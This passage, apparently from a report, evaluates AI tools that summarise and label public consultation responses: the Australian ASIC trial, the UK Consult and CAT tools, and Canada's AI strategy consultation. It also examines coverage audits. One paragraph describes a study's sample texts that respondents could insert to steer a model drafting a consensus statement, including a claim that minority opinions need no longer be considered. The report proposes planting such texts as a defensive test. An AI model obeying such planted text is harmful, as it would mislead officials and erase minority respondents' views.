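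Neither test measured whether models drop the smaller side of a dispute. The software looked for unusual opinions within each side, and a person who feels outnumbered may belong to the majority.

The judge could also have created part of the gap. It may give low scores to unusual opinions because its training data contained few like them, even when the summary includes them. The comparison with random groups cannot rule this out, because those groups contain mostly ordinary opinions. Yang and Wang's simulation showed the same problem with labels when most of the mistakes were in one group. To settle this, researchers would need to have people check a sample of the unusual opinions against the summaries.

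It is also unclear how much of the gap is specific to machines, because the team did not test summaries written by people, who may neglect unusual opinions as much or more. The team asked the models for "an overall summary" and did not ask them to include minority views.

### Comparisons with summaries written by people

The best-known comparison between a model and government staff used a model that is now very old. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, had Amazon Web Services run the trial between 15 January and 16 February 2024. It used five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, which reprints an article from the news site Crikey, reports that ten ASIC employees and Llama2-70B, a model that Meta released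 in 2023, summarised the submissions with similar instructions. They had to pick out mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, and give page numbers.

Five ASIC assessors marked the summaries without knowing that AI had written some of them. Johnson (2024) reports in *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI* that the human summaries scored 61 out of 75 and the model's scored 35. People did better on every criterion and every submission. The assessors generally thought the model could create extra work, because staff would have to check its output against the originals.

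ASIC's chair told senators that the model's summary was bland but "wasn't misleading". But Amazon's draft report recorded misleading information, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The assessors' comments in interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good* show several kinds of failure. One summary wrongly treated legal professional privilege as a conflict of interest. Another presented recommendations from an attachment as the submission's own. A third might have passed a sentence-by-sentence check for accuracy, but it opened with a minor recommendation about government procurement, which was neither the inquiry's subject nor the submission's main point.

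The trial was small, and the testers had only a week to improve the model and its instructions. Three of the five assessors said afterwards that they had suspected AI was involved, so the marking was not completely blind. The employees also knew what ASIC cared about, which helps when the task is to find what matters to ASIC. The result is good evidence about Llama 2 in early 2024 but little evidence about current models.

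Victoria University of Wellington's *Trialling large language models to summarise responses to public consultations* describes a project with New Zealand's ministries for business, education and primary industries. The partners tried three language models for summarising and analysing consultations. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation has since said it used a model to analyse all 22,821 submissions on a proposed regulatory standards bill, according to RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions*. RNZ also describes a researcher's test of ChatGPT on public feedback in Hamilton. The researcher warned that a slight change in the instructions could change the results.

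The most recent comparison with human writers is much larger than the Australian one. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested five models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The source texts included very long documents, scientific papers, sets of related news articles and European Union laws. Three people assessed each summary without knowing who or what had written it.

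They ranked the human summary above the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence. A reader who judges a summary by how well it flows could therefore prefer the less informative one. Liu and colleagues also used newly written human summaries, in case the models had benefited from seeing the earlier ones in training, and the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew.

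Liu and colleagues found that good human summaries were still better than those of the leading models of early 2026. They did not test consultation responses, and their human writers were not officials working to a short deadline, so the result does not show that a ministry's summaries would also be better. AI companies have since released stronger models.

### Losses that better models can reduce

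Some failures are plain mistakes, such as the confusion over legal privilege in the Australian trial, and a better model should make fewer of them. However, newer models tended to do worse than older ones in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Models often left out details that limited a finding, which made it sound broader than it was. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases, even when told to be accurate.

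The newest models in that study date from early 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but the type of mistake matters for consultations. If a trade body writes that its rural members cannot recruit qualified staff, a summary might report that businesses cannot recruit. An official could then cite national figures to reject a point that was only about rural businesses. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest testing models for this error before using them, and reducing the randomness in their output.

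Models also omit more when the source is long. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026) breaks reference texts into individual claims and checks how many appear in summaries of long documents with images. GPT-5 included 90% of the claims overall, but a smaller share when the source was about 64,000 tokens long (very roughly 50,000 words). Most models did worse at including claims than at avoiding unsupported ones. Training raised a small Qwen model's share of included claims from 73% to 85%.

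Larger models do not always write fairer summaries. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested 13 models on sets of news articles with different political leanings, and medium-sized models often did better than larger ones across its five measures of fairness. In DeliberationBank, by contrast, larger models in the Qwen family generally scored higher, although that score combined representation with informativeness, neutrality and approval. An institution that wants balanced summaries should test for balance separately rather than infer it from a model's general quality.

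The way an institution uses a model can also affect the quality of its summaries. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) studied summaries of particular political perspectives. Generating several summaries and selecting the highest-scoring one gave the best coverage and faithfulness. According to the study, models available by mid-2025 could already write high-quality summaries of this kind, and training them on preferences between summaries improved them further. However, if the scoring method overlooked rare points, the selected summary would too.

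Another technique is to have the model work out how common each opinion is before it writes the summary. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that this can help larger models cover minority opinions better. It works less reliably in smaller models, which may struggle to extract the frequencies.

Respondents might also try to manipulate the summary. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) contains sample texts that someone could insert to influence a model as it drafts a consensus statement. One cites high public support for an unspecified policy and adds that considering minority opinions is no longer necessary. A civil servant would probably recognise this as an attempt to give orders to the reader. An institution can plant similar texts among old responses to test whether its model recognises them too.

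### Losses in any short summary

Even a perfect model would have to omit 50 points if respondents made 60 and the summary had room for ten. A model designed to represent as many people as possible will choose the ten most common points. Replacing a point made by 400 people with the engineer's warning about the lock would represent 399 fewer people. A score based on average coverage would therefore fall, even though the minister would be much better informed.

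Average scores like those in DeliberationBank have a weakness: they reward a summary for including what many people wrote, whether or not it affects the decision. An institution can instruct a model to include any danger to life, however few people mention it, but someone has to decide on that rule. In a ten-point summary, including the danger will also push out another point.

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) shows how strongly repetition can affect which points are kept when answers are combined. It tested a system that merged three models' answers to a research question into one, and a judge checked the result against a list of points that a good answer should include. The merged answer kept 99.1% of the points found in all three answers, 85.7% of those found in two, and 51.1% of those found in only one. Overall, it kept 88% of the points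 found in at least one answer, but a reader given only that figure would not learn that nearly half the points found in a single answer were lost. Combining 10,000 public responses is much harder than combining three answers.

Readers in Liu and colleagues' study found human summaries more informative than the models' summaries, even though the human ones were shorter relative to their sources. Length therefore does not explain everything that the models of early 2026 lose, and they could have fitted more useful information into the same space. The models also followed the order of the source more closely, while people were more willing to reorganise the material around an argument.

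Some models may write less than they have room for. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote shorter, more abstract summaries of videos. These were fluent, but in some tests they covered fewer of the facts and events that human writers had included. Asking for more detail might recover some of the missing ones.

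Often, the institution could also allow a longer summary. At 25 words each, the 60 points would take 1,500 words, which a minister could read in about six minutes. The engineer's warning would then be included without a special rule, although it might need one to appear near the top. If respondents made 2,000 separate points, the summary would take 50,000 words, and someone would have to choose which points the minister reads.

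## British government tests of tools that sort and count responses

The British government has published tests of two tools, Consult and the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), that label responses by theme instead of summarising them. Labels are easier to check than summaries because a person can label the same response and compare the results. Both tools scored highly, but in most of the tests the reviewers started from the tool's answers and corrected them.

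### How Consult and CAT work

Consult is a chain of instructions to a language model. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o when DSIT published its record of the tool in May 2025. Consult identifies topics separately for supporters and opponents of a proposal, and gives a reason for each label. The Incubator for AI had also tried BERTopic, an older program that groups similar texts, but users found its topics hard to understand, and it could not easily assign several topics to one response.

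The Department for Transport developed CAT with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body for data science and AI, and runs it on Google's Gemini models. Several separate model runs look for themes in the same responses. Each run gets the responses in a different random order, in case a response's position affects how much attention the model gives it. Further runs merge the themes and record why, so that officials can trace a merged theme back to the original versions. Officials can also ask for separate lists of themes from supporters and opponents, or from organisations and individuals.

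CAT has several models check each response and assigns a theme only if most of them detect it. Suppose three models each have an 80% chance of detecting a theme, and their mistakes are independent. The majority then detects it about 90% of the time. If each model has only a 30% chance, the majority detects it about 22% of the time. Majority voting therefore helps with themes the models usually detect, but makes CAT even more likely to miss those they usually miss, such as an oddly worded warning. Both effects are smaller in practice because similar models make many of the same mistakes.

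A language model assigns a probability to each word it produces, and the department had also hoped that low probabilities would point to doubtful labels. But the models assigned probabilities close to 100% to every label the team tested, including ones that human reviewers thought were wrong.

The search for "golden insights", the rare themes that matter for policy, happens while the models draw up the list of themes. In a consultation on booking driving tests, with about 25,600 responses per question, officials ended up with an average of 16 main themes and 64 golden insights per question. CAT can also flag individual responses that contain technical expertise, personal experience or a concrete proposal, so an official could find the engineer's warning about the platform gate even if it matched no theme on the list.

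### The Scottish pilot

Six reviewers divided up the responses to the Scottish cosmetics consultation. They saw each response beside a list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and changed any they disagreed with. Makinson and colleagues report that the reviewers left the labels on 60% of responses unchanged and the average F1 score was 0.76.

The median check took 23 seconds. Responses that took 20 to 30 seconds to check averaged 48 words, which most people can read in about 11 seconds. That left 10 to 20 seconds to compare the response with a list of 10 to 18 themes. Reviewers spent longer on long responses, so they were probably reading them. But seeing a suggested answer tends to pull people's own answers towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A changed label is therefore good evidence that the reviewer disagreed with Consult, while an unchanged one is weaker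 evidence that the reviewer would have chosen it unaided.

The largest disagreement was about "Other", the label for a point not on the list of themes. Consult used it 47 times and the reviewers used it 793 times, on about 14% of responses. In a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they removed Consult's label "No reason given". Consult had therefore recorded some people as giving no reason when their reason was missing from the list. The figure of 793 overstates the problem, because reviewers sometimes used "Other" for negative comments or after overlooking a listed theme.

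When the reviewers looked at these responses again, they often found that Consult's original long list had included the missing point. Officials had lost it while shortening the list, which they found exhausting, partly because they feared they could not change the themes later. They advised other departments to trust the tool's themes more. However, Consult rarely alerted officials to gaps in the shortened list.

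Makinson and colleagues give detailed figures for question 2, which had the fewest themes. The last column below is calculated from their record of how often reviewers removed each label.

| Theme | Consult's count | Reviewers' count | Responses both marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 | 234 |
| B | 277 | 329 | 259 |
| C | 109 | 142 | 107 |
| H | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| J | 6 | 10 | 5 |

Consult ranked theme A first and theme B second, while the reviewers ranked them the other way round. The evaluators point out that both rankings had the same top three themes and that no theme's position differed by more than one place. Still, an official who asked Consult for the most common theme would have received the wrong answer.

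Theme J stayed at the bottom of the list even though Consult found only five of the ten responses that contained it. Ten responses are too few to measure the tool's accuracy on rare themes, and it found 11 of the 12 responses that contained theme H. But theme J shows that a theme can keep its rank even when the tool misses half the responses that contain it. The order was less stable on other questions. In four of the six, one theme moved four or five places.

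### The water review and the 83% figure

In 2025 the Independent Water Commission reviewed how England and Wales regulate their water companies. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the review in about two hours for £240, and experts took 22 hours to check the results. The sorting cost about half a penny per response. If 22 hours was the total staff time, the experts had about 1.6 seconds per response, so they must have checked only a sample. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds per response, they could have checked about 3,400.

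The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, and about 96% came through surveys and template letters organised by campaign groups. The official online form drew 1,605. Where a campaign survey asked the same questions as the form, the commission analysed the answers together. It considered the rest separately.

Water companies, regulators and environmental groups often sent long submissions that did not follow the form, and policy experts analysed these individually. This made sense because they contained a lot of evidence and would have been hard to sort by question. It also meant that an organisation with staff to write a long submission got an expert reader, while an engineer who filled in the form might not.

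The government compared Consult's labels with those of two groups of experts. It announced that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These figures are not comparable, because Consult had two chances to match on each response and the groups had only one.

If "agree" means choosing exactly the same themes, a fairer figure is Consult's average agreement with each group, which was roughly 60 to 69 out of 100 responses. The two groups agreed with each other on 55 responses and disagreed on 45, and Consult matched at least one group on 83. The average is lowest if Consult matched one group on all 45 disputed responses and both groups on another 38, which gives 38 plus half of 45, or about 60. It is highest if Consult matched both groups on all 55 undisputed responses and one group on 28 others, which gives 69.

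Consult's average agreement with a single group was therefore between about 60% and 69%. That is still higher than 55%, but by 5 to 14 points instead of 28. The F1 scores in the same announcement are a better comparison, because each compares only two sets of labels. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The UK government did not say in the announcement whether the groups had seen Consult's labels before choosing their own.

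### Two rounds of checking at the benefits department

The largest test used Pathways to Work, a 2025 consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) on reforming health and disability benefits. DWP wanted evidence from a sample before deciding whether to use Consult on every response. Makinson and colleagues report that 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to the 17 questions.

In the first round, two reviewers separately checked Consult's labels on 1,000 answers to each question. The two reviewers chose the same themes for 65% of the answers, with an F1 score of 0.710. Policy experts then gave further feedback on the themes. In the second round, one reviewer checked each of 70,738 answers and left Consult's labels unchanged on 73% of them, with an F1 score of 0.816. The evaluators concluded that Consult's labels were closer to the reviewers' than the reviewers' were to each other.

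The two scores come from different rounds, so they do not establish this. If the revised themes were clearer, two reviewers would probably have agreed more in the second round too. Nobody measured that agreement, because each answer in that round had only one reviewer.

Consult's labels were also on screen in both rounds. If two reviewers each changed the labels on a random 20% of answers, each would agree with Consult on 80% of answers, but they would agree with each other on only about 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Consult would look closer to both reviewers because both started from its labels. Real reviewers will often correct the same obvious mistakes, which raises their agreement with each other. Seeing the same labels may also make reviewers agree more than they would unaided, so even 0.710 may be too high for two people working independently.

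A smaller test used responses from an online campaign. In the first round, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second round, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. Such a large jump suggests that something important had changed between rounds, perhaps the list of themes or the reviewers' understanding of it. The evaluators took the results as a sign that Consult matches and may surpass the usual agreement between people. But the only figure for agreement between people comes from the first round, when Consult scored slightly lower.

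Reviewers could choose "None of the above" when an answer made a substantive point that was not on the list, and did so for 4.5% of answers in the second round. The evaluators reasonably inferred that the list had not missed any very common theme. However, 4.5% of 70,738 answers is about 3,200. Some may have been repetitive or trivial, but any unusual and important point missing from the list would also have been among them. Consult did not have this option in the test, so it could not report that a theme was missing.

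When the evaluators tested whether the order of themes had changed, they also left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers, because a difference of a few answers can move a rare theme several places. The remaining 140 themes moved by half a place on average, and none moved more than three. Each question had 3,113 to 5,000 answers, so the threshold excluded themes raised by as many as 150 to 250 people.

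DWP had to draw up the themes before the consultation closed, so later responses might have raised different issues. After the deadline, reviewers checked 200 answers to each question, and Consult's F1 score was 0.849. This is reassuring evidence that Consult could apply the existing themes to late responses, but weaker evidence that the themes covered any new issues those responses raised, because F1 mainly measures agreement on themes already on the list.

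**Disabled respondents.** A tool that misread disabled people's responses more often than others' would be especially harmful in a consultation on disability benefits. The evaluators found almost no difference between people who reported a health condition or disability, for whom Consult's F1 score was 0.819, and those who reported none, for whom it was 0.815. Reviewers marked "None of the above" on 4.41% and 4.39% of the two groups' answers respectively. For people who preferred not to say, the F1 score was 0.808 and the "None of the above" rate was 5.80%.

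These results make it unlikely that Consult had a large bias against disabled people as a whole. They do not rule out problems for a smaller group, such as people whose condition affects how they write, because the analysis grouped all disabilities together. The scores also would not show any misreadings that reviewers accepted.

The Department for Transport ran a similar check on CAT with people who had answered three questions online. The department found no systematic difference in accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or first language. Computer Weekly incorrectly reported that CAT was less accurate for some groups. But the check included only 11 people aged 70 or older and only seven with no formal qualifications. The department recruited everyone through a research website, so people who struggle with written English or computers were probably under-represented.

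### Labelling from scratch and correcting CAT's labels

The tests of CAT are the most useful for judging the effect of anchoring, because the department ran both a blind and a non-blind evaluation. In the blind evaluation, people labelled responses without seeing CAT's answers. In the non-blind one, social researchers corrected labels that CAT had already assigned.

| | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---|---|
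| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses checked | 9,098 | 720 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Most of the improvement was in precision, which is what anchoring would produce. In the blind evaluation, CAT added many labels that people had not chosen. In the non-blind evaluation, reviewers saw such labels and usually kept them. They removed some, and said that CAT occasionally inferred too much from a response or misclassified its sentiment.

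The data also differed. Eight of the 11 blind questions came from research exercises in which paid online workers wrote the answers and helped to label them. If these workers missed themes that CAT correctly found, its precision score would fall. On the three questions that the department's own researchers labelled, CAT scored 0.86, 0.90 and 0.71, an average of 0.82. Counting only these three questions narrows the 18-point gap by about 7 points. Anchoring may explain much of the rest, but so may easier questions and improvements to CAT before the later pilots. Nobody labelled the same responses both ways, so the effects cannot be separated.

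The department's researchers also seem to have influenced one another. On one question about transport strategy, two researchers independently labelled the same 50 responses and reached a kappa of 0.77. On two other questions, one researcher labelled all the responses and the other reviewed 10% of the labels, and agreement was 0.99. The questions were different, but the contrast suggests that people are reluctant to overrule labels from a colleague as well as from a machine. A department that wants to measure its human analysts' reliability should also have them label responses separately.

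The strongest evidence for CAT comes from eight questions for which three online workers labelled the responses separately. On every question, agreement (kappa) was 0.02 to 0.05 higher between CAT and the workers than among the workers themselves. Anchoring cannot explain this small advantage because the workers had not seen CAT's labels.

CAT agreed less with the two researchers who labelled the 50 responses on transport strategy (a kappa of 0.60) than they did with each other (0.77). The researchers had written the codebook together and discussed new codes, so they knew more about the themes than CAT could get from the theme names alone. On a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine, CAT scored 0.92 and two researchers scored 0.75 against each other, but CAT's score came from comparing its labels with versions that people had corrected.

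People also did better than Consult in an early test that the incubator completed in November 2024. Two policy advisers and Consult labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided the correct labels. DSIT reports that Consult matched the senior adviser on 62% of responses, while the two advisers, who apparently had not seen Consult's labels, did so on 70% to 73%. The two advisers matched each other on only 62%. The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may close the gap. A department could check by having staff label only a few hundred responses before they see the tool's answers.

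When people and CAT listed themes separately, CAT found 124 of the people's 165 themes, or 75%. Its recall on individual questions ranged from 57% to 85%. Only half of CAT's themes matched one on the human lists, though some of the others may have been real points that people had missed. A language model did the matching and made some mistakes. In live use, officials reviewed CAT's list and seldom added a theme, so recall rose to 90%.

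The closest comparison comes from the transport strategy exercise, where CAT's recall averaged 75% on three questions in the blind evaluation and 84% on 19 questions in live use. Two later exercises, on driving tests and ports, raised the overall live figure because officials added no main themes to any of the 12 questions. The team had improved CAT by then, so the lack of additions may reflect better lists of themes as well as more trusting reviewers.

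Recall for golden insights was also 90% in live use, but this is very weak evidence that CAT found most of them. Suppose ten of the 25,600 people who answered a question about driving tests raised a point that CAT missed. An official who read a random sample of 120 responses would have only a 5% chance of seeing it. Officials can't add themes they never see, so recall would look high however many rare ones CAT had missed. A researcher later checked the labels on the driving-test responses, but only for the main themes.

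The search for rare themes is still a good idea, and 64 per question is far more than most human codebooks would contain. The department could measure how well it works by adding unusual but important points to an old set of responses and counting how many CAT finds.

### What the tools save

The evaluators' case for the tools does not depend on them labelling better than people. Human labellers often disagree, so no tool could match all of them, and a score well below 1 may be the best anyone can achieve. *i.AI's approach to evaluation*, from the Incubator for AI, points out that no tool can beat human work if that work counts as 100% by definition. People also make slips that software avoids. In the 2024 test, the two advisers skipped responses, put labels in the wrong place or misapplied the method on 29 of 1,200 occasions.

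Consult labelled the 2024 sample in three minutes, whereas people took six hours, and the incubator estimated that it was 400 times cheaper. That estimate covers only the labelling, not settling the themes or checking the results. Across central government, DSIT estimates that analysing 23 million answers to consultation questions takes people 75,000 working days and costs £20 million a year, or about 87p per answer.

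The Department for Transport includes more of the work people still do in its estimate that CAT cuts the cost of handling a medium-sized consultation (about 15,000 responses) by 50% to 70%. People still have to design the questions, review the themes and write the report. By the time of the evaluation, CAT had analysed 200,000 responses, and the department estimated that it had saved £500,000 and 15,000 hours.

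Those totals are based on the assumption that people would otherwise have analysed every response rigorously, but officials sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a very large consultation. In such cases the department saves less than the total, because it would never have spent all that money. It also gets some analysis of responses that nobody would otherwise have examined, which may benefit respondents more than the saving does.

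In small consultations, officials can use these tools and still read everything. The call for evidence on ports received an average of 34 responses per question, and the team reviewed all of them along with CAT's labels. Users reported that CAT saved time even at this scale. In Scotland, reviewers also read every response, and they said Consult left them more time to work out what the responses meant for policy. None of the evaluations measured how officials used the time they saved, so it is plausible but unproven that the tools improve decisions.

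The UK government has since used Consult on 38 live consultations in ten departments. In July 2026 DSIT opened a waiting list because demand exceeded capacity. The government plans to offer the tool to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. By September 2026, the Incubator for AI's *Site Map* listed evaluations of Consult on only four exercises: the Scottish, water and benefits consultations, and a call for evidence on digital inclusion that received 800 responses. According to the UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan*, every response to that call was reviewed both manually and with AI tools.

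The incubator also worked with the innovation charity Nesta to discuss Consult with 144 members of the public in 18 sessions. The incubator reports strong support and says participants welcomed the tool's built-in human oversight. The Scottish reviewers would have preferred not to check every response, but they were not ready to trust the output without any checks. Departments will have to decide how much checking to keep as they take on larger consultations, and public support may depend on their decision.

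### Whether the order of themes drives policy

The evaluators of Consult worry little about errors that don't change the order of themes, because the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* calls theme rankings "the key driver of policy recommendations". None of the published evaluations tests this claim by tracking what happened to a policy after officials saw the rankings.

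The order of the themes does matter for some purposes. An official reporting on 16 themes will probably discuss the most common ones at greatest length, and the public will expect the government to answer the most common objections. If the five leading themes are the same whether a person or a machine does the labelling, the report will probably have much the same structure. That may be good enough for an official who wants an overview of a very large consultation.

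The Department for Transport, however, holds that because respondents choose whether to respond, a common theme does not necessarily influence policy more than a rare one. It values qualitative responses mainly for their depth and context. Similarly, civil servants told Colson and Geeson that they cared more about new evidence than about the number of objections.

The Scottish consultation itself is a counterexample to the incubator's claim. The practitioners' argument comparing electrocautery with electrolysis prevailed over the majority's preference, and the theme's rank would not have shown that argument.

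The order of themes can be unstable even when the labels are fairly good. In the blind evaluation of CAT, the rank correlation between its order and the human order averaged 0.86, but it was only 0.51 on one question. Two-thirds of the themes on that question were almost equally common, so a few different labels could move a theme several places. In such a case the order is not very meaningful, even if people did all the labelling.

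Officials could check the incubator's claim by adapting Ascher's idea of testing a model on an old rulemaking. They would list the arguments that led them to change a proposal, then see how many appeared in the tool's themes or in the responses it flagged. Electrocautery would be a good first case for Consult because the written responses contained the argument and the government has published its reasons for the change.

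## Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

The British evaluations compared a tool's labels with a person's. Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy allows a more direct test, because the government published both the responses and its summary of them.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, ran the consultation online from 1 to 31 October 2025. It asked 26 questions under eight headings, such as research and talent, education and skills, and public trust. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 people and organisations gave over 64,600 responses, the most in the department's history. On average, each participant answered fewer than six questions, and each question drew about 2,500 responses. A task force of 28 experts also wrote 32 reports.

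Some critics did not take part in the consultation. The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost reports in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that more than 150 people and organisations signed an open letter asking for more time, a more balanced task force and a rewritten survey. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the group behind the letter said it would boycott the consultation, and that it later set up a rival one. Comparing the responses with the summary cannot show what the critics who stayed away would have written.

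### How ISED sorted the responses

In December 2025 Global News reported that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said an internal AI platform was translating and summarising the comments. ISED used SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool that looks for keywords, topics and sentiment. It also built what it calls a classification pipeline, in which four language models cleaned up the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes. The models were Command A from the Canadian company Cohere, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash.

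Staff reviewed the results at several stages. ISED states that the pipeline had "at least a 90% success rate" in assigning responses to categories, but does not say what counted as a success or how many responses staff checked. At a 90% success rate, about 6,500 responses would be in the wrong category. The errors might also be concentrated in a few themes. If 7% of respondents held a certain view, the pipeline could misfile all their responses and still have a success rate above 90%.

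ISED consulted outside researchers, who suggested using the task force reports to improve the search for minority opinions. ISED then drafted its report partly from text the pipeline generated, "paraphrased or taken directly". Attard-Frost objects that readers can't tell which passages the models wrote, what prompts they received or how staff verified the text.

ISED published its report on 2 February 2026. The British tools produced theme counts, but ISED's report has none and describes what "respondents" or "many" wanted without giving figures. Its passage on education and skills covers the answers to three questions in about 100 words. ISED emphasises that the method was months faster than traditional analysis, and says in its conclusion that the report does not give "a granular view" of the consultation.

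### The dispute over consensus

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, law professor Michael Geist accuses the government of presenting disagreements as a consensus that did not exist. He based the accusation on the 32 expert reports, which ISED had also processed with AI, not on the public responses. He uploaded the reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and areas of disagreement. Nearly all the experts thought trust was essential, but some wanted regulation quickly while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. Geist found that ISED's summary largely omitted this dispute and also left out the experts' complaints that the government was too slow.

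Geist compared one AI summary with another, and he had asked his models to look for disagreement. If ISED had not, the instructions might explain the difference, rather than a wish to hide anything. But the disagreement was real. Jaxson Khan, a former ISED policy adviser, looked through some of the expert reports and concluded that the "diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not", according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. Scassa notes that people slant summaries too, but warns that a description of a technical system can make the result look more objective than it is.

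ISED's account of the public responses also becomes milder as the report goes on. In the section on trust, ISED writes that many respondents were strongly sceptical of generative AI and demanded strict regulation, with penalties for breaking the rules. In the conclusion, ISED omits the scepticism and the penalties, and reports a "general consensus" that trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification, audits and AI literacy programmes. Scassa calls this "a rather convenient consensus" around the government's likely plans.

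Some of the conflict is still visible in the report. ISED writes that stakeholders "were divided" between optimism and scepticism, and its conclusion mentions strict liability laws in connection with security. Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026) also describes the results as showing deep scepticism of the technology.

The technology news site BetaKit searched the responses for keywords to supply the missing numbers. Its article *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that 35.6% of entries contained words about economic benefits and 34.6% contained words about harms. BetaKit took this as a sign of a divided public, but the same person may have mentioned both. The keywords also appeared in some of the questions. One asked how Canadian research could remain "ethically grounded", so an answer containing "ethical" was not necessarily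 a complaint. Still, the search suggests that respondents raised harms about as often as benefits, which ISED's report did not show.

BetaKit asked the minister's office about these findings and about how the pipeline had weighted the responses. A spokesperson pointed to the published summary and data and said the government was working to involve under-represented groups. The spokesperson did not comment on the weighting. The government does not appear to have answered Geist directly.

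Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the finished strategy on 4 June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* acknowledges concerns about jobs, privacy and trust, promises to face them, and calls this "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". The consultation cannot support that claim, because the respondents were self-selected and ISED never reported how many of them supported each position.

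### How Mahajan measured coverage

In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (2026), Sachit Mahajan, a computational social scientist at ETH Zurich, used the published data to test how closely ISED's summary matched the responses. Mahajan studied two of the eight headings: education and skills, and safe AI and public trust. For each, ISED summarised the public responses in six sentences.

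For each heading, Mahajan joined each person's answers into one text, then removed texts that were very short, off-topic, nearly identical to another or in French. This left 2,496 texts on education and 2,757 on trust. Most of the writers had answered on both topics, so the 5,253 texts came from 2,861 of the 11,383 participants. Because the French texts were removed, the audit can't show how well the summary represented the people who wrote them.

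An embedding model then turned each text, and each sentence of the summary, into a list of 3,072 numbers. Such a list works like an arrow in a space with 3,072 dimensions, and the model is trained so that texts with similar content get arrows that point in similar directions. Mahajan measured how similar the directions were with the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (r · s) ÷ (|r| × |s|)

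Here r is the list for the response and s is the list for the summary sentence. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom is the lengths of the two arrows multiplied together. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The coverage of a response is its highest similarity to any of the six sentences. Suppose someone writes that schools should teach children to question what a chatbot tells them, and the response's similarities to the six sentences are 0.48, 0.52, 0.33, 0.61, 0.57 and 0.40. The coverage is 0.61, probably from the sentence about critical thinking, and the other five numbers have no effect. The actual average coverage was 0.51 on education and 0.53 on trust.

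Software also grouped responses with similar embeddings into clusters, nine on education and seven on trust. A language model named each cluster based on the ten responses nearest its centre.

### The comparison with random text

An average of 0.51 means little without a comparison. In the current version of the audit, Mahajan reports that both official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of exactly the same length, but the difference was statistically significant only with some embedding models. This finding replaces the main claim of the first version, published in April 2026, that the summaries did worse than randomly chosen responses.

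The April comparison gave the random text an advantage. Mahajan had drawn six whole responses at a time and treated each as one sentence of a summary. On education, these sets had an average coverage of 0.565, against 0.514 for the official summary. But each response could contain answers to three questions, so it had more chances than a single sentence of ISED's summary to resemble what other people wrote.

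The new result is only mildly favourable to ISED, because random text is a low standard for a summary that staff have checked. Mahajan also found that sentences selected from the responses could cover them better than the official summary at the same length, including the responses that the summary covered worst. Software chose those sentences to raise coverage, so the test shows that a higher score was possible, but not that a minister would have found the sentences more useful.

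Another argument in the April version is weak for a reason unrelated to the random text. On education, about 77% of the key phrases in the summary also appeared in the responses, but only 13% of the key phrases in the responses appeared in the summary. Any accurate short summary would produce this pattern, which Mahajan called inconsistent with "good-faith compression". The responses contained 2,272 different key phrases and the summary had 30, so most of the phrases had to be left out.

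### Who had low coverage

In April, Mahajan called a response "excluded" if its coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. By this test, the summaries excluded 16.9% of responses on education and 15.3% on trust.

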